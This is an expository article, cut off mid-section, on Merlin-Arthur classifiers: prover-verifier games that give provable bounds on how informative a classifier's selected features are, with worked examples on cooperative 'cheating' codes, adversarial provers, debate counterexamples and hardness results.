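# Merlin-Arthur classifiers and provable bounds on how informative an explanation's features are

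## What is a Merlin-Arthur classifier, and what makes a feature a good explanation?

A Merlin-Arthur classifier is a machine-learning system that classifies inputs, such as images or rows of a table, using a small part of each input. One component selects the part and a second component predicts the class from that part alone, so the part also serves as an explanation of the decision. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed the design at the Zuse Institute Berlin. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, they used the classifier's measured error rates to derive a lower bound on how informative the selected parts are about the class. They were responding to a weakness of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of neural networks understandable to people. Its best-known tools highlight the pixels or words that supposedly mattered to a decision,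 but most of these tools rely on heuristics, and nobody can verify that the highlighted parts are the ones that mattered.

Suppose a Merlin-Arthur classifier has to tell 2s from 4s in MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits, and the image is a 4. Merlin, the cooperative prover, sees the whole image and can show a limited number of its pixels to Arthur, the verifier. He picks pixels that should make Arthur answer "4", and Arthur does. Morgana, the adversarial prover, has the same image and the same limit, but she wants Arthur to answer "2". She might send part of a stroke that also appears in many 2s. Arthur does not know which prover sent the pixels. He may answer "don't know" if he cannot make out a class, and that answer is good enough against Morgana.

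In practice, Arthur is a neural network. Each prover is either another neural network, trained to pick pixels, or an optimisation routine that searches for them separately in each picture.

### The game in symbols

An input x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, or equivalently a set of pairs, each giving a position and its value. A feature z is a subset of those pairs, and "z ⊆ x" means that x contains z. A feature can include dark pixels as well as bright ones, since missing ink can also be evidence. One can restrict features further, for instance to connected patches or to at most k pixels, where k is the mask size.

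A feature selector maps every input x to a feature contained in x. Merlin (M) and Morgana (M̂) are both feature selectors, so M(x) ⊆ x and M̂(x) ⊆ x. Morgana can therefore choose misleading pixels but cannot invent any. A feature classifier A maps each feature to −1, 0 or 1, where −1 and 1 are the classes and 0 means "don't know". The theory covers only two classes and assumes that every input x has exactly one correct class, c(x).

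Two error rates describe how well the game goes for Arthur:

- Completeness error: ε_c = the larger, over the two classes l, of P[A(M(x)) ≠ l] for x drawn from class l.
- Soundness error: ε_s = the larger, over the two classes l, of P[A(M̂(x)) = −l] for x drawn from class l.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 twos and 1,000 fours. With Merlin's features, Arthur correctly classifies 970 of the twos and 950 of the fours, so the completeness error, taken from the worse class, is 0.05. Morgana gets him to say "4" on 20 of the twos and "2" on 10 of the fours, so the soundness error is 0.02. "Don't know" counts as a failure when Merlin sent the feature but not when Morgana did, so an Arthur who always abstains has a soundness error of 0 and a completeness error of 1. An Arthur who answers "4" to everything is right about half of all inputs, but both of his errors are 1 because he gets every two wrong.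 *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which gives Arthur concepts instead of pixels, treats abstention the same way and measures soundness as how often he is correct or abstains when Morgana picks the evidence.

The names and the two conditions come from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. László Babai introduced the Arthur–Merlin version, in which the prover can see the verifier's coin tosses, in 1985. The usual definition, restated in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), requires that for a true statement some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3 (completeness), and that for a false statement no prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3 (soundness).

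In the classifier, "this picture shows a 4" takes the place of the statement and the feature takes the place of the proof. In complexity theory, the probabilities run over the verifier's coin tosses, separately for each statement. Here they run over randomly drawn inputs, so the soundness error can be small even if Morgana always wins on a few pictures. The formal Arthur tosses no coins, so repeating the exchange, the standard way to shrink the error of an interactive proof, would not reduce his error. Soundness in complexity theory also requires that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement. When there are too many features to try them all, the classifier is tested against only one particular Morgana, and the theory has to compensate with an assumption about her strength.

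### Precision and information

Low error rates are only a means. A person who reads the explanation wants a feature that settles the class by itself, and precision measures this. For a feature z taken from an input y,

precision of z = P[c(x) = c(y) | z ⊆ x],

the probability that a random input containing z has the same class as y. One feature that Wäldchen and colleagues show, selected by Merlin from a 4, occurs in 13 MNIST images, and all 13 are 4s. Its estimated precision is 13/13 = 1. Had three of them been 2s, it would be 10/13, or about 0.77. When both classes are equally common, a precision of 0.5 means that the feature is worthless as evidence. At the other extreme, the whole picture, taken as a feature, has precision 1 by definition, because every input has only one class. High precision is worth something only in a small feature, hence the cap on mask size.

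The average precision, Pr(M), is the mean of this quantity over the inputs from which Merlin selects features. If he finds a feature of precision 1 in 80% of inputs and one of precision 0.5 in the remaining 20%, then Pr(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A high average limits how many inputs can have a feature with low precision. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs whose feature has a precision below 1 − δ is at most (1 − Pr(M))/δ. With an average precision of 0.99 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of inputs get a feature with precision of at least 0.9.

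The headline result of the 2024 paper concerns information, which requires one more function. The binary entropy

H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about a yes-or-no matter that has probability p. It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. The class entropy H(c) is the uncertainty about the class before one has seen anything: 1 bit for balanced classes, about 0.47 bits if one class makes up 90% of the data. The information of a feature is the drop from there to the uncertainty that remains among inputs containing the feature:

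I(c; z ⊆ x) = H(c) − H(c | z ⊆ x).

For balanced classes the conversion looks like this:

| Precision of the feature | Remaining entropy (bits) | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last percentage point of precision, from 0.99 to 1, adds about 0.08 bits, nearly twice what each of the nine points before it adds on average. Because of this steepness near 1 (the slope of H_b is infinite there), Wäldchen and colleagues state their theorems in terms of precision and convert at the end. The conversion also works for averages. Since H_b is concave, the average of the entropies is never larger than the entropy of the average (Jensen's inequality), and so

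average information of Merlin's features ≥ H(c) − H_b(Pr(M)).

In the case above, where Pr(M) = 0.9, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.53 bits. The true average is 0.8 bits, because four fifths of the features carry a full bit and the others carry none. The bound tells us nothing unless we know that average precision exceeds one half, because H_b falls with rising precision only above that point. If we know only that precision is at least 0.4, the features could still be no better than chance.

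High information is a weaker requirement than high precision, because a feature can be informative while indicating the wrong class. If an odd-looking 4 contains a feature otherwise found almost exclusively in 2s, that feature has a precision near 0 but carries nearly a full bit of information.

The papers call I(c; z ⊆ x) the mutual information between the feature and the class, but it differs from Shannon's mutual information. Shannon's measure relates two random variables, here the class and whether the feature is present, and averages over both presence and absence. The papers' measure conditions only on the feature being present. Suppose the classes are balanced and a feature occurs in 1% of inputs, all of them 4s. When the feature is present, no uncertainty about the class remains, so it carries 1 bit by the papers' measure. Shannon's measure also includes the 99% of inputs without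 the feature. Of these, 0.49/0.99, or 49.5%, are 4s, which leaves an entropy of 0.9999 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 0.01 bits.

Both numbers are correct, but the papers' measure suits an explanation because someone looking at a feature already knows it is present and wants to know what that implies. Unlike Shannon's quantity, this measure can be negative. Suppose 90% of inputs belong to one of two classes, and a feature occurs in the same number of inputs from each. Seeing the feature raises the uncertainty from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so its "information" is −0.53 bits.

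The probability is taken over all complete inputs that contain the feature, whether or not Merlin would have picked it from them. Turan's *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability* gives an example from the Berlin group in which half the pictures containing "sea" show boats and half show islands, but Merlin sends "sea" only for boats. Merlin and Arthur can cooperate in this way to reach high accuracy with uninformative features, which is why the setup includes Morgana.

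### Inputs that nobody has seen

For small features in MNIST, we can measure precision directly by counting the images that contain them, as with the 13 fours. This doesn't work in richer data, because a feature large enough to indicate the class will very likely occur in only one image of the dataset, the one it came from. Its measured precision would then be 1 out of 1, and we can't learn anything from that.

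The usual substitute is a model of the missing pixels. One keeps the feature, fills in the rest of the picture many times, and measures how often the answer stays the same. A filled-in picture has no true label, so the answer has to come from a classifier, and "precision" then refers to the classifier's output. The result depends on how one fills in the rest, and Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate two ways this can go wrong.

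The simplest model draws every missing pixel independently of the others. Suppose we take an entirely black picture, keep only the pixels inside the outline of a cat, and fill the rest with random noise. The result is a black cat on a speckled background, and a classifier detects a cat that wasn't in the original. Independent noise ignores the correlations between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, where a black region would most likely continue in black and the outline would disappear. This matters in practice because some explanation methods use an optimiser to find the few pixels that give the highest classifier score. Under this model, the optimiser can reach a high score by selecting pixels from a plain surface in the shape of an object that isn't in the image.

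A generative model trained on real pictures fills gaps far more plausibly, but it can hide a classifier's faults. Suppose a faulty classifier recognises ships by the water around them, and someone selects the ship as the feature and has the generator complete the picture. Ships are always on water in the training data, so the generator adds water, the classifier outputs "ship" because of it, and the ship itself looks like a sufficient reason for the decision. The same would happen with a classifier that recognises horses by a source tag that photographers left in the corner of horse pictures, if the generator had learned to add the tag. This failure is the more troubling one for an auditor, because the classifier and generator may have learned their bias from the same data, and those are the biases an audit is meant to find.

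Better generators reduce the problem but do not solve it. Wäldchen (2023) points out in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that there is no known way to bound how far a generative model departs from the true distribution. Comparing the two would require many samples for each of many possible features, and even the largest datasets do not contain that many. A precision computed with a generator therefore relies on the assumption that the generator is close to the true distribution.

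### The cost of searching

Even if the distribution were known exactly, finding a small feature with high precision for a given neural network would still be computationally hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019; journal version 2021, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved this for functions Φ that take d bits and return one bit. They call a set S of input positions δ-relevant for an input x if fixing x on S and drawing all other bits uniformly at random leaves the output unchanged with probability at least δ. This is precision with the network's output in place of the true class and uniform noise in place of the data.

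Their example function is Φ = (x₁ and x₂) or (not x₃), which returns 1 on the input (1, 1, 1). A random input gives 1 with probability 5/8. Fixing x₁ at its value in the input raises this to 3/4, and fixing both x₁ and x₂ raises it to 1, so those two bits are a complete explanation. Fixing only x₃ lowers it to 1/4, which is worse than fixing nothing. Trying every subset is easy with three bits, but d bits have 2^d subsets, and for each one there may be exponentially many ways to fill in the remaining bits.

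Deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k positions exists is NP^PP-complete for δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, which puts the problem beyond the reach of conventional computing. The counting part becomes easy if one tolerates a gap of 0.1 instead of distinguishing a probability of exactly δ from one slightly below it. Then 220 random completions suffice to judge a given set with an error probability of at most one third. Finding the set remains hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest relevant set within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α > 0. Returning all d positions already achieves a factor of d, so the theorem rules out any substantial improvement on returning the entire input.

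The proof uses explanations to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of its variables makes it true. Given a formula, one builds a function that returns 1 if the formula is true or if a very long row of extra bits is all 1, and asks for an explanation of the input in which every bit is 1. If the formula is satisfiable, fixing comparatively few bits makes it true with high probability. If it is not, nearly the whole row must be fixed to make the function likely to return 1. An algorithm that could tell small explanations from large ones, even roughly, would therefore decide satisfiability, the standard example of a problem believed to have no efficient solution. Logical circuits of this kind can be rewritten as neural networks, so the result applies to those too, and according to the 2024 paper two layers are enough. The paper stresses that this is a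 worst-case result. Many problems that are NP-hard in general can be solved in practice.

An efficient algorithm exists for a relaxed version of the problem. The hardness theorem asks for small features on every input and compares their size with the smallest feature of the given input. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) asks for small features only on most inputs and compares their size with the average over all inputs, called the certificate complexity C. Its algorithm adds one position at a time, always the one that does most to make the output stable under random changes to the remaining bits. A greedy heuristic by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin instead adds whichever position raises precision most. It can fail on a function as simple as "exactly one of two particular bits is 1", because no single bit raises the precision, so the heuristic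 may add every irrelevant bit before it finds the two relevant ones.

The guarantee is nevertheless useless for images because the exponents in its bound on feature size are too large. Multiplying out the steps of the proof gives a feature size of at most the order of C⁶/(ε³⁰δ²⁷), where 1 − ε is the precision and 1 − δ is the share of inputs on which the algorithm succeeds. For a very simple function with C = 2, a precision of 0.9 and success on 90% of inputs, that is about 6 × 10⁵⁸ positions, ignoring constants, while a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. The algorithm may well return smaller features, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the problem to a size bound that grows too quickly with the dimension of the data, but the dimension does not appear in the bound. The theorem also assumes binary inputs drawn uniformly at random, which for images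 means pictures of pure noise, so it does not solve the problem of the unknown distribution.

The Merlin-Arthur classifier method trains a new network, Arthur, instead of explaining an existing one. His training alternates between masked and whole pictures, but when he classifies in the game he sees only the feature, so there is no question about which part of the input he used. The features he accepts may still be uninformative. Wäldchen and colleagues handle this as deep learning usually does, by using a heuristic and verifying success afterwards. Training a neural network is also a hard problem in theory, and gradient descent, the standard training method, isn't guaranteed to produce a good classifier, so engineers run it and then measure accuracy on test data. Here the three players train against one another with no guarantee that they will settle on informative features, and the completeness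 and soundness errors on test data take the place of accuracy. Measuring these errors requires labelled test inputs and the trained players, but no guesses about what the hidden pixels might have been.

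## Why is an adversary needed?

Researchers built models that classify from a selected part of the input several years before the Merlin-Arthur classifier, and the early ones had no Morgana. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced an influential one for text. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a review. A second network, the classifier, receives only those words and predicts whether the review is positive. The two are trained together for accuracy, with a penalty for picking too many words or scattering them across the text, but without labels showing which words are the right ones. If the classifier is accurate, it seems that the words must be informative, because the classifier has no other input.

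That conclusion is wrong because the classifier can also learn from the selector's choice. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives a minimal example. The selector shows the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, so the classifier can achieve perfect accuracy using only the word's position. The word itself may be as uninformative as "the". The selector must predict the sentiment from the whole text, which a large enough network can do, and encode it in the position of the word it shows. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration, and Wäldchen and colleagues call it cheating. It requires no intent, since training rewards accuracy and such a code is one way to achieve it.

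### Cheating in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues looked for such codes in models trained on reviews of how a beer looks. A classifier that read the full text reached 82.3% accuracy. Lei's model reached 76.4%, and its selector tended to pick colour words. One positive review praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the selector picked "dark-brown/black color". Since most of these reviews begin with the colour, Yu and colleagues suspect that the two networks had divided the colours into a positive and a negative set and were using them as signals. Another possible explanation is that drinkers prefer some colours to others.

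A second experiment gives stronger evidence. This time the selector also received the label that another classifier had predicted from the full text, so it had the label to communicate before it chose any words. With about eight words per review, the pair reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 87.1% from the full text. Yu and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the words the selector had left out, and it reached 85.8%. When they removed words at random instead, the remaining words gave 83.1%. The selector had therefore removed slightly less of the evidence than random selection would have, yet its partner was almost as accurate as a classifier given the full text.

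They also compared the selections with human judgement, using beer reviews that covered several aspects and in which annotators had marked the passages about appearance. With a tenth of the words selected, giving the selector the predicted label raised accuracy from 82.1% to 87.1% but lowered the share of selected words that lay in the marked passages from 86.1% to 68.4%. Accuracy alone therefore cannot certify that an explanation is good.

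### How Morgana breaks the code

Wäldchen and colleagues use the boats and islands from the earlier example to show how an adversary stops cheating. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of each, and all of them show both sea and sky, so each feature has a precision of 0.5. If Merlin shows the sea for boats and the sky for islands, Arthur soon learns to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky, and his completeness error is 0. Morgana breaks this code in four steps:

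1. She shows Arthur the sky from boat pictures and the sea from island pictures. He gets every one of them wrong, so the soundness error is 1.
2. Arthur cannot tell who sent a feature, so he can protect himself only by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky. The soundness error falls to 0.
3. Merlin's features now get the same answer. The code no longer works, and the completeness error rises to 1.
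4. Merlin changes to features that occur in only one class, such as a hull or a palm tree. Arthur can safely accept these because Morgana will not find a hull in a picture of an island. Both errors are now 0.

Arthur cannot keep half of the code either. If he still answers "boat" to sea and says "don't know" only to sky, Morgana can show him the sea from every island picture, and the soundness error is 1 again. Merlin can only use a feature that Arthur accepts, and if that feature is just as common in the other class, Morgana can use it there to fool Arthur. The exception is data with high asymmetric feature correlation, where the misleading features are concentrated in so few inputs of the other class that Morgana can rarely use them.

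Real training is less orderly than the four steps, and the players may never reach the last one. Arthur might keep answering "don't know" to nearly everything. Anyone measuring the completeness error would notice, because it would stay high.

### Measuring cheating on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues measure how much of Arthur's success comes from a code by separating two things he can learn when Merlin sends him a feature z. He can learn that the input contains z, and that Merlin chose z from everything the input contains. An observer who knows only the first has uncertainty H(c | z ⊆ x) about the class, and one who knows both has uncertainty H(c | M(x) = z). The difference is the information that Merlin's choice conveys beyond the feature itself. For the boats and islands, the first uncertainty is 1 bit and the second is 0.

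In MNIST, one can estimate the first quantity by counting the images that contain z. For the second, Arthur's error rate provides an upper limit through Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory:

H(c | M(x) = z) ≤ H_b(P_e) + P_e log₂(|C| − 1),

where P_e is the share of inputs that Arthur gets wrong with Merlin's features and |C| is the number of classes. To see why, imagine someone who knows Arthur's answer and wants to know the true class. She first has to find out whether the answer is right, which takes at most H_b(P_e) bits on average. If it is right, she is done. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P_e, she still has to find out which of the other |C| − 1 classes is the true one, and that takes at most log₂(|C| − 1) bits. Someone who knows the feature can work out Arthur's answer, so she is at least as well informed.

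Subtracting this limit from the first quantity gives what Wäldchen and colleagues call the cooperative information:

I_coop = max(0, H(c | z ⊆ x) − H_b(P_e) − P_e log₂(|C| − 1)).

With five equally common classes, the class entropy is 2.32 bits. Suppose 2 bits of uncertainty about the class remain among the images that contain Merlin's feature, and Arthur errs on only 5% of inputs. By Fano's inequality, someone who also knows that Merlin chose the feature has at most 0.29 + 0.10 = 0.39 bits of uncertainty left. Merlin's choice must therefore have provided at least 1.61 bits of information about the class.

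If Arthur can abstain, the last factor in the formula should be log₂ |C|, because "don't know" counts as an error but doesn't rule out any class. This correction can only lower the estimate of cheating, and by very little when errors are rare.

Wäldchen and colleagues ran the experiment on the digits 1 to 5, with Merlin either as an optimiser or as a neural network, each with and without Morgana, and trained every version ten times. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low as they reduced the mask size, even though the class entropy of the features rose, meaning that Merlin's pixels revealed less about the digit. With Morgana, and with the soundness error below 0.05, the cooperative information fell to zero even at small mask sizes. Arthur's error rate rose as the masks shrank, as one would expect of honest players, since a few pixels are often not enough to tell which of the five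 digits they come from.

A cooperative information of zero does not prove that no cheating took place. The formula gives a lower bound on cheating, and a high error rate alone can reduce that bound to zero. The result is convincing only because Merlin's features were also highly informative when Morgana took part.

The experiment matters for other explanation methods too, because many of them amount to a Merlin without a Morgana. If Merlin is a network, the pair is a self-explaining classifier like Lei's. If Merlin is an optimiser, the method resembles rate-distortion explanation, one of the pixel searches that can produce artefacts like the black cat on the speckled background. Wäldchen and colleagues attribute that failure to the same lack of robustness against an adversary. They argue that designers of self-explaining systems should explain how their systems avoid cheating.

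### The first adversarial selectors

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) used an adversarial selector before Wäldchen and colleagues did, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. Their method gives each class its own three players. For the class "positive", a helpful selector picks words from positive reviews, an adversarial selector picks words from negative ones, and a discriminator judges which selections come from a positive review. Both selectors try to convince the discriminator that theirs do. The method also outputs the adversary's selections, because they show evidence against the correct label, such as the complaints in a favourable review.

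Chang and colleagues prove that, when everyone plays optimally, the adversary copies the helpful selector as far as its own texts allow. It shows each word as often as the helpful selector does, or as often as the word occurs in the adversary's texts, whichever is less. Suppose that 90% of reviews in both classes contain a comma. If the helpful selector uses commas as its signal, the adversary can show them just as often, and the discriminator can only guess. But if "delicious" occurs in 30% of positive and 5% of negative reviews, the adversary can show it in at most 5% of its texts, so with balanced classes the word correctly indicates a positive review at least six times out of seven. The same theorem establishes that, under a limit on length, the helpful selector's best strategy is to choose words that are more common in its own class and that maximise a class-specific relative of mutual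 information.

The theorem assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, and that the selectors decide about each word separately. Neither assumption holds for real text, where "good" means something else after "not". Wäldchen and colleagues point out that if features were independent, one could simply model the data distribution, and the game would be unnecessary. The theorem also covers only two classes and optimal players. It gives no number for how informative the selected words are when a trained adversary fools the discriminator on, say, 3% of texts, which is the case that matters in practice.

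The networks that Chang and colleagues trained read words in context, so the theorem does not describe them exactly. Still, on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews, their selections agreed better with human annotations than those of two other methods. On the sixth, the aroma of beer, Lei's model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 57.3, against 40.1 for theirs. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because the annotated aroma passages often mix praise and criticism, while their selector looks for only one of the two.

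The Merlin-Arthur classifier merges the players of all classes into one Arthur, one Merlin and one Morgana. Arthur answers "don't know" when every class-wise discriminator would reject the feature. Merging helps in practice with image data, because a single network can learn edges and corners once for all classes and can use the fact that each input has only one correct class.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues also merged the two provers into one. As Wäldchen and colleagues describe it, this single prover picks a class at random and produces evidence for it. The helpful and hostile roles can then share all their parameters. But with ten classes, only about one piece of evidence in ten supports the correct class, so a user would often have to wait for a valid classification.

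Their theoretical result concerns equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy. If a strategy with perfect completeness and soundness exists and the players reach it, they have no reason to leave it. As *Neural Concept Verifier* summarizes it, the verifier can learn robust rules under suitable conditions even if the prover argues for arbitrary answers.

Perfect play is often impossible when features are small. A few pixels from a carelessly written 4 may also occur in a 2, so Arthur must either reject some honest evidence or accept some misleading evidence. In the digit experiments with small masks, the players moved back and forth between these two errors during training. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore wanted a bound that holds for imperfect players and requires no equilibrium. One can stop training at any point, measure the two errors and apply the bound.

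### Two other adversaries, and codes that survive them

Morgana makes the sea-and-sky code fail because she can take a feature that Arthur accepts for one class and send it to him, on its own, from an input of the other class. Some adversarial designs omit this test, and for two of them Wäldchen and colleagues constructed data on which the players classify perfectly using uninformative features.

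*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. When debate is applied to classification, Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's features together before he decides. The counterexample uses pairs of numbers as inputs. One class contains (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and (9, 8). A feature is one of the two numbers, together with its position. For example, "the first number is 3" fits (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) in the other, so it gives no evidence of the class.

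Merlin always shows the smaller number. Arthur considers all inputs that fit what he has seen and answers with the class of the one with the largest sum. If the input is (3, 4), Merlin shows the 3. If Morgana shows the 4, only (3, 4) fits. If she repeats the 3 or shows nothing, (3, 4) and (3, 2) both fit, and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4) because its sum is larger. The same reasoning works for every other input, whatever Morgana does.

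The published example has a small flaw. The numbers at the two ends, 1 and 9, occur in only one class, so they are informative. An example with four cards avoids this. A red circle and a blue square belong to class A, and a red square and a blue circle belong to class B, so each colour and each shape occurs once in each class. Merlin shows the colour of an A card and the shape of a B card. If Morgana shows the other property, Arthur knows the whole card. If she does not, he can still identify the class, because a colour means A and a shape means B. This code would fail in the Merlin-Arthur game, because Morgana could send "red" from the red square, which is a B card, and Arthur would answer "A".

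A guarantee for debate would thus need restrictions on the data or on Arthur's strategies that rule out such cases. The example concerns a single exchange in which each side shows one feature, so we cannot infer from it how a debate over several rounds before a human judge would turn out.

Yu and colleagues, who had found the codes in the beer reviews, proposed the other design. Their adversary is a classifier that tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. The selector is trained to help its partner predict the label while preventing the adversary from doing so. This would stop the sea-and-sky code, because a selector that showed only the sea would leave the boat's hull for the adversary to use.

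They set three conditions for a good selection. It must predict the label as well as the full text does, it must be short and made up of few pieces, and the remainder must leave the label more uncertain than the selection does, by at least a fixed margin. They prove that any selection meeting all three optimises their training objective. But these conditions measure the uncertainty that remains after seeing the selector's output, which corresponds to H(c | M(x) = z), rather than after learning only that the text contains the selected features, H(c | z ⊆ x). Information that the selector encodes in its choice of what to select therefore counts in its favour.

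Wäldchen and colleagues use this gap in an example with four film reviews, where the word "The" serves as a negation. The trick works with these four:

| Review | Class | Selected words | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is quite good | positive | good | The film is quite |
| The film is quite bad | negative | bad | The film is quite |
| The film is not good | negative | The, good | film is not |
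| The film is not bad | positive | The, bad | film is not |

The partner learns that "good" alone means positive and "bad" alone means negative, and that "The" reverses the meaning. It classifies all four reviews correctly. The remainder classifier can only guess, because each remainder occurs once in each class. Yet every selection is worthless as evidence, because "good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so does "The" together with "good". Morgana would break this code too, since she could send "good" from "The film is not good" and Arthur would answer "positive".

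The example needs a word that reverses the meaning of another, and such words are common in text. Wäldchen and colleagues rule out a bound as general as their own for the design as it stands. They do not claim that trained models are likely to find codes like the one in the example, and they think a careful reformulation of the objective might exclude such codes.

The remainder adversary helped considerably in practice. When Yu and colleagues added it to the selector that knew the predicted label, the share of selected words within the marked passages rose from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 86.2%. On the reviews about appearance, accuracy using only the leftover words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%. This is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the evidence remained outside the selection.

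## What is guaranteed against a perfect adversary, and why not on all the data?

In the digit experiments, Morgana was a neural network or an optimiser, and either can overlook a misleading feature. A perfect Morgana always finds one if there is one in the input. Wäldchen and colleagues prove the min-max theorem, which gives a guarantee against a perfect Morgana. The theorem requires no assumptions about how features are distributed or correlated, but its guarantee holds only after setting aside some of the inputs.

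Call an input a failure if Arthur does not name the correct class from Merlin's feature, or if Morgana gets him to name the wrong class. Now fix Merlin's strategy M, give Arthur the strategy that suits it best, and let Morgana do as much damage as she can. The share of failures is then

ε_M = min over A, max over M̂, of P[A(M(x)) ≠ c(x) or A(M̂(x)) = −c(x)].

The completeness and soundness errors are each the error rate on the class where that rate is higher, but ε_M is a single fraction of all the data. An input on which Arthur fails against both provers counts only once toward ε_M.

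According to the theorem, there is a set D′ containing at least 1 − ε_M of the data on which Merlin's features completely determine the class. If Merlin selects a feature from an input in D′, every other input in D′ that contains that feature belongs to the same class. The average precision within D′ is therefore 1.

### Why the theorem is true

Let D′ be the set of inputs that are not failures. For any y in D′, let z be the feature that Merlin selects from y.

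1. Since y is not a failure, Arthur names the class of y when he sees z.
2. Suppose D′ also contains an input x that includes z but belongs to the other class.
3. Morgana can then show Arthur z from x. He sees exactly what Merlin showed him before, so he gives the same answer, which is wrong for x.
4. This makes x a failure, so it cannot be in D′ after all.

The argument relies on Arthur seeing only the feature and on Morgana being allowed to use any feature Merlin can. It also requires Morgana to be perfect, because a weaker Morgana might fail to find z, and x would then wrongly remain in D′. Merlin can be arbitrarily bad, but a bad Merlin makes ε_M large and D′ small.

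Arthur does not have to be optimal either, because the four steps work for any Arthur if we replace ε_M with the share of inputs on which he fails. An auditor can therefore apply the result to the network they are auditing. In the earlier test set of 1,000 twos and 1,000 fours, Arthur failed on 80 images with Merlin's features, and Morgana fooled him on 30, so he failed on at most 110 of the 2,000 images, or 5.5%. If that Morgana was perfect, Merlin's features determine the class on the remaining 94.5%.

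The theorem also covers inputs that nobody has collected, because D′ is a part of the whole distribution. The test images are used only to estimate how large that part is.

### Fish and fruit

A guarantee for all the data, such as Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_M, would be more convenient. Wäldchen and colleagues use an invented dataset of 14 images to show that this inequality can fail. The images contain six different fish and six different fruits, and each fish or fruit is a feature.

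| Class | Images with one object | Crowded image | Merlin shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | six, each with a different fish | all six fruits | a fish |
| 1 | six, each with a different fruit | all six fish | a fruit |

Arthur answers "−1" to any fish and "1" to any fruit, which is correct for all 12 images with one object. The image with six fruits belongs to class −1 but has no fish, so Merlin cannot convince Arthur of the right class, and Morgana can show any of the fruits to convince him of the wrong one. The image with six fish fails in the same way. Two of the 14 images fail, so ε_M = 1/7.

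No other Arthur would do better against this Merlin. If Arthur accepts even one fish as evidence for class −1, Morgana can fool him by showing him that fish from the crowded image. If he accepts none, he gets all six single-fish images wrong.

Suppose one of the fish is a salmon. It appears in two images, once alone (class −1) and once with the other five fish (class 1), so its precision is 1/2 and it carries no information about the class. The same is true of the other 11 objects, so the average precision is 1/2, well below the 6/7 that the inequality would require.

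Without the two crowded images, the salmon appears only in class −1, and every other object appears in only one class. The remaining 12 images are the set D′ in the theorem and make up exactly 1 − ε_M of the data, so no version of the theorem can guarantee a larger set in general.

However, someone who sees only the salmon does not know whether the image it came from belongs to D′. A randomly chosen image belongs to D′ with probability 6/7, but this probability drops to 1/2 among images that contain the salmon, which are the ones that matter for judging this feature.

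The mismatch grows with the number of objects. With n fish and n fruits there are 2(n + 1) images and still only two failures, so ε_M = 1/(n + 1). For n = 99, Arthur fails on 1% of the images, but every feature still has a precision of 1/2. *Interactive Classification 3*, a blog post on Wäldchen's website, notes that ε_M can be made arbitrarily small this way if enough features fit into one input.

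### Why Morgana cannot break this code

Morgana could break the sea-and-sky code because all 1,000 pictures of islands contained sea, which let her fool Arthur on every one. Here she has six fish to choose from, but they are all in the same image. The soundness error counts the inputs on which she wins, regardless of how many features would have worked on each.

Such a code therefore works even against a perfect adversary if its features are spread over many inputs in the class where Merlin uses them and concentrated in few inputs in the other class. Arthur's low error rates then show only that the features are informative as a group. Of the seven images that contain any fish, six belong to class −1, so "there is a fish" is good evidence for that class. "There is a salmon" is not, because the salmon appears in only one of those six images and also in the seventh, which contains all six fish.

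Wäldchen makes the same distinction in his later paper. The error rates are enough to calculate the precision of the whole set of features that Arthur accepts, but not the average precision of the individual features that Merlin sends. His example replaces the fish and fruit with four letters and four digits. Both success rates are 4/5, although each letter has a precision of 0.5.

Yu and colleagues' design, in which an adversary sees whatever the selector left out, has the same weakness. If Merlin shows the only fish in an image, nothing remains that could help the adversary, so it can identify the class only in the two crowded images. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that any information bound for that design would also have to account for crowding, at least if it starts from the two classifiers' accuracy on the whole dataset.

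### How to measure the crowding

The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, expresses the crowding as a number. Its definition looks forbidding, but one can build it up in stages.

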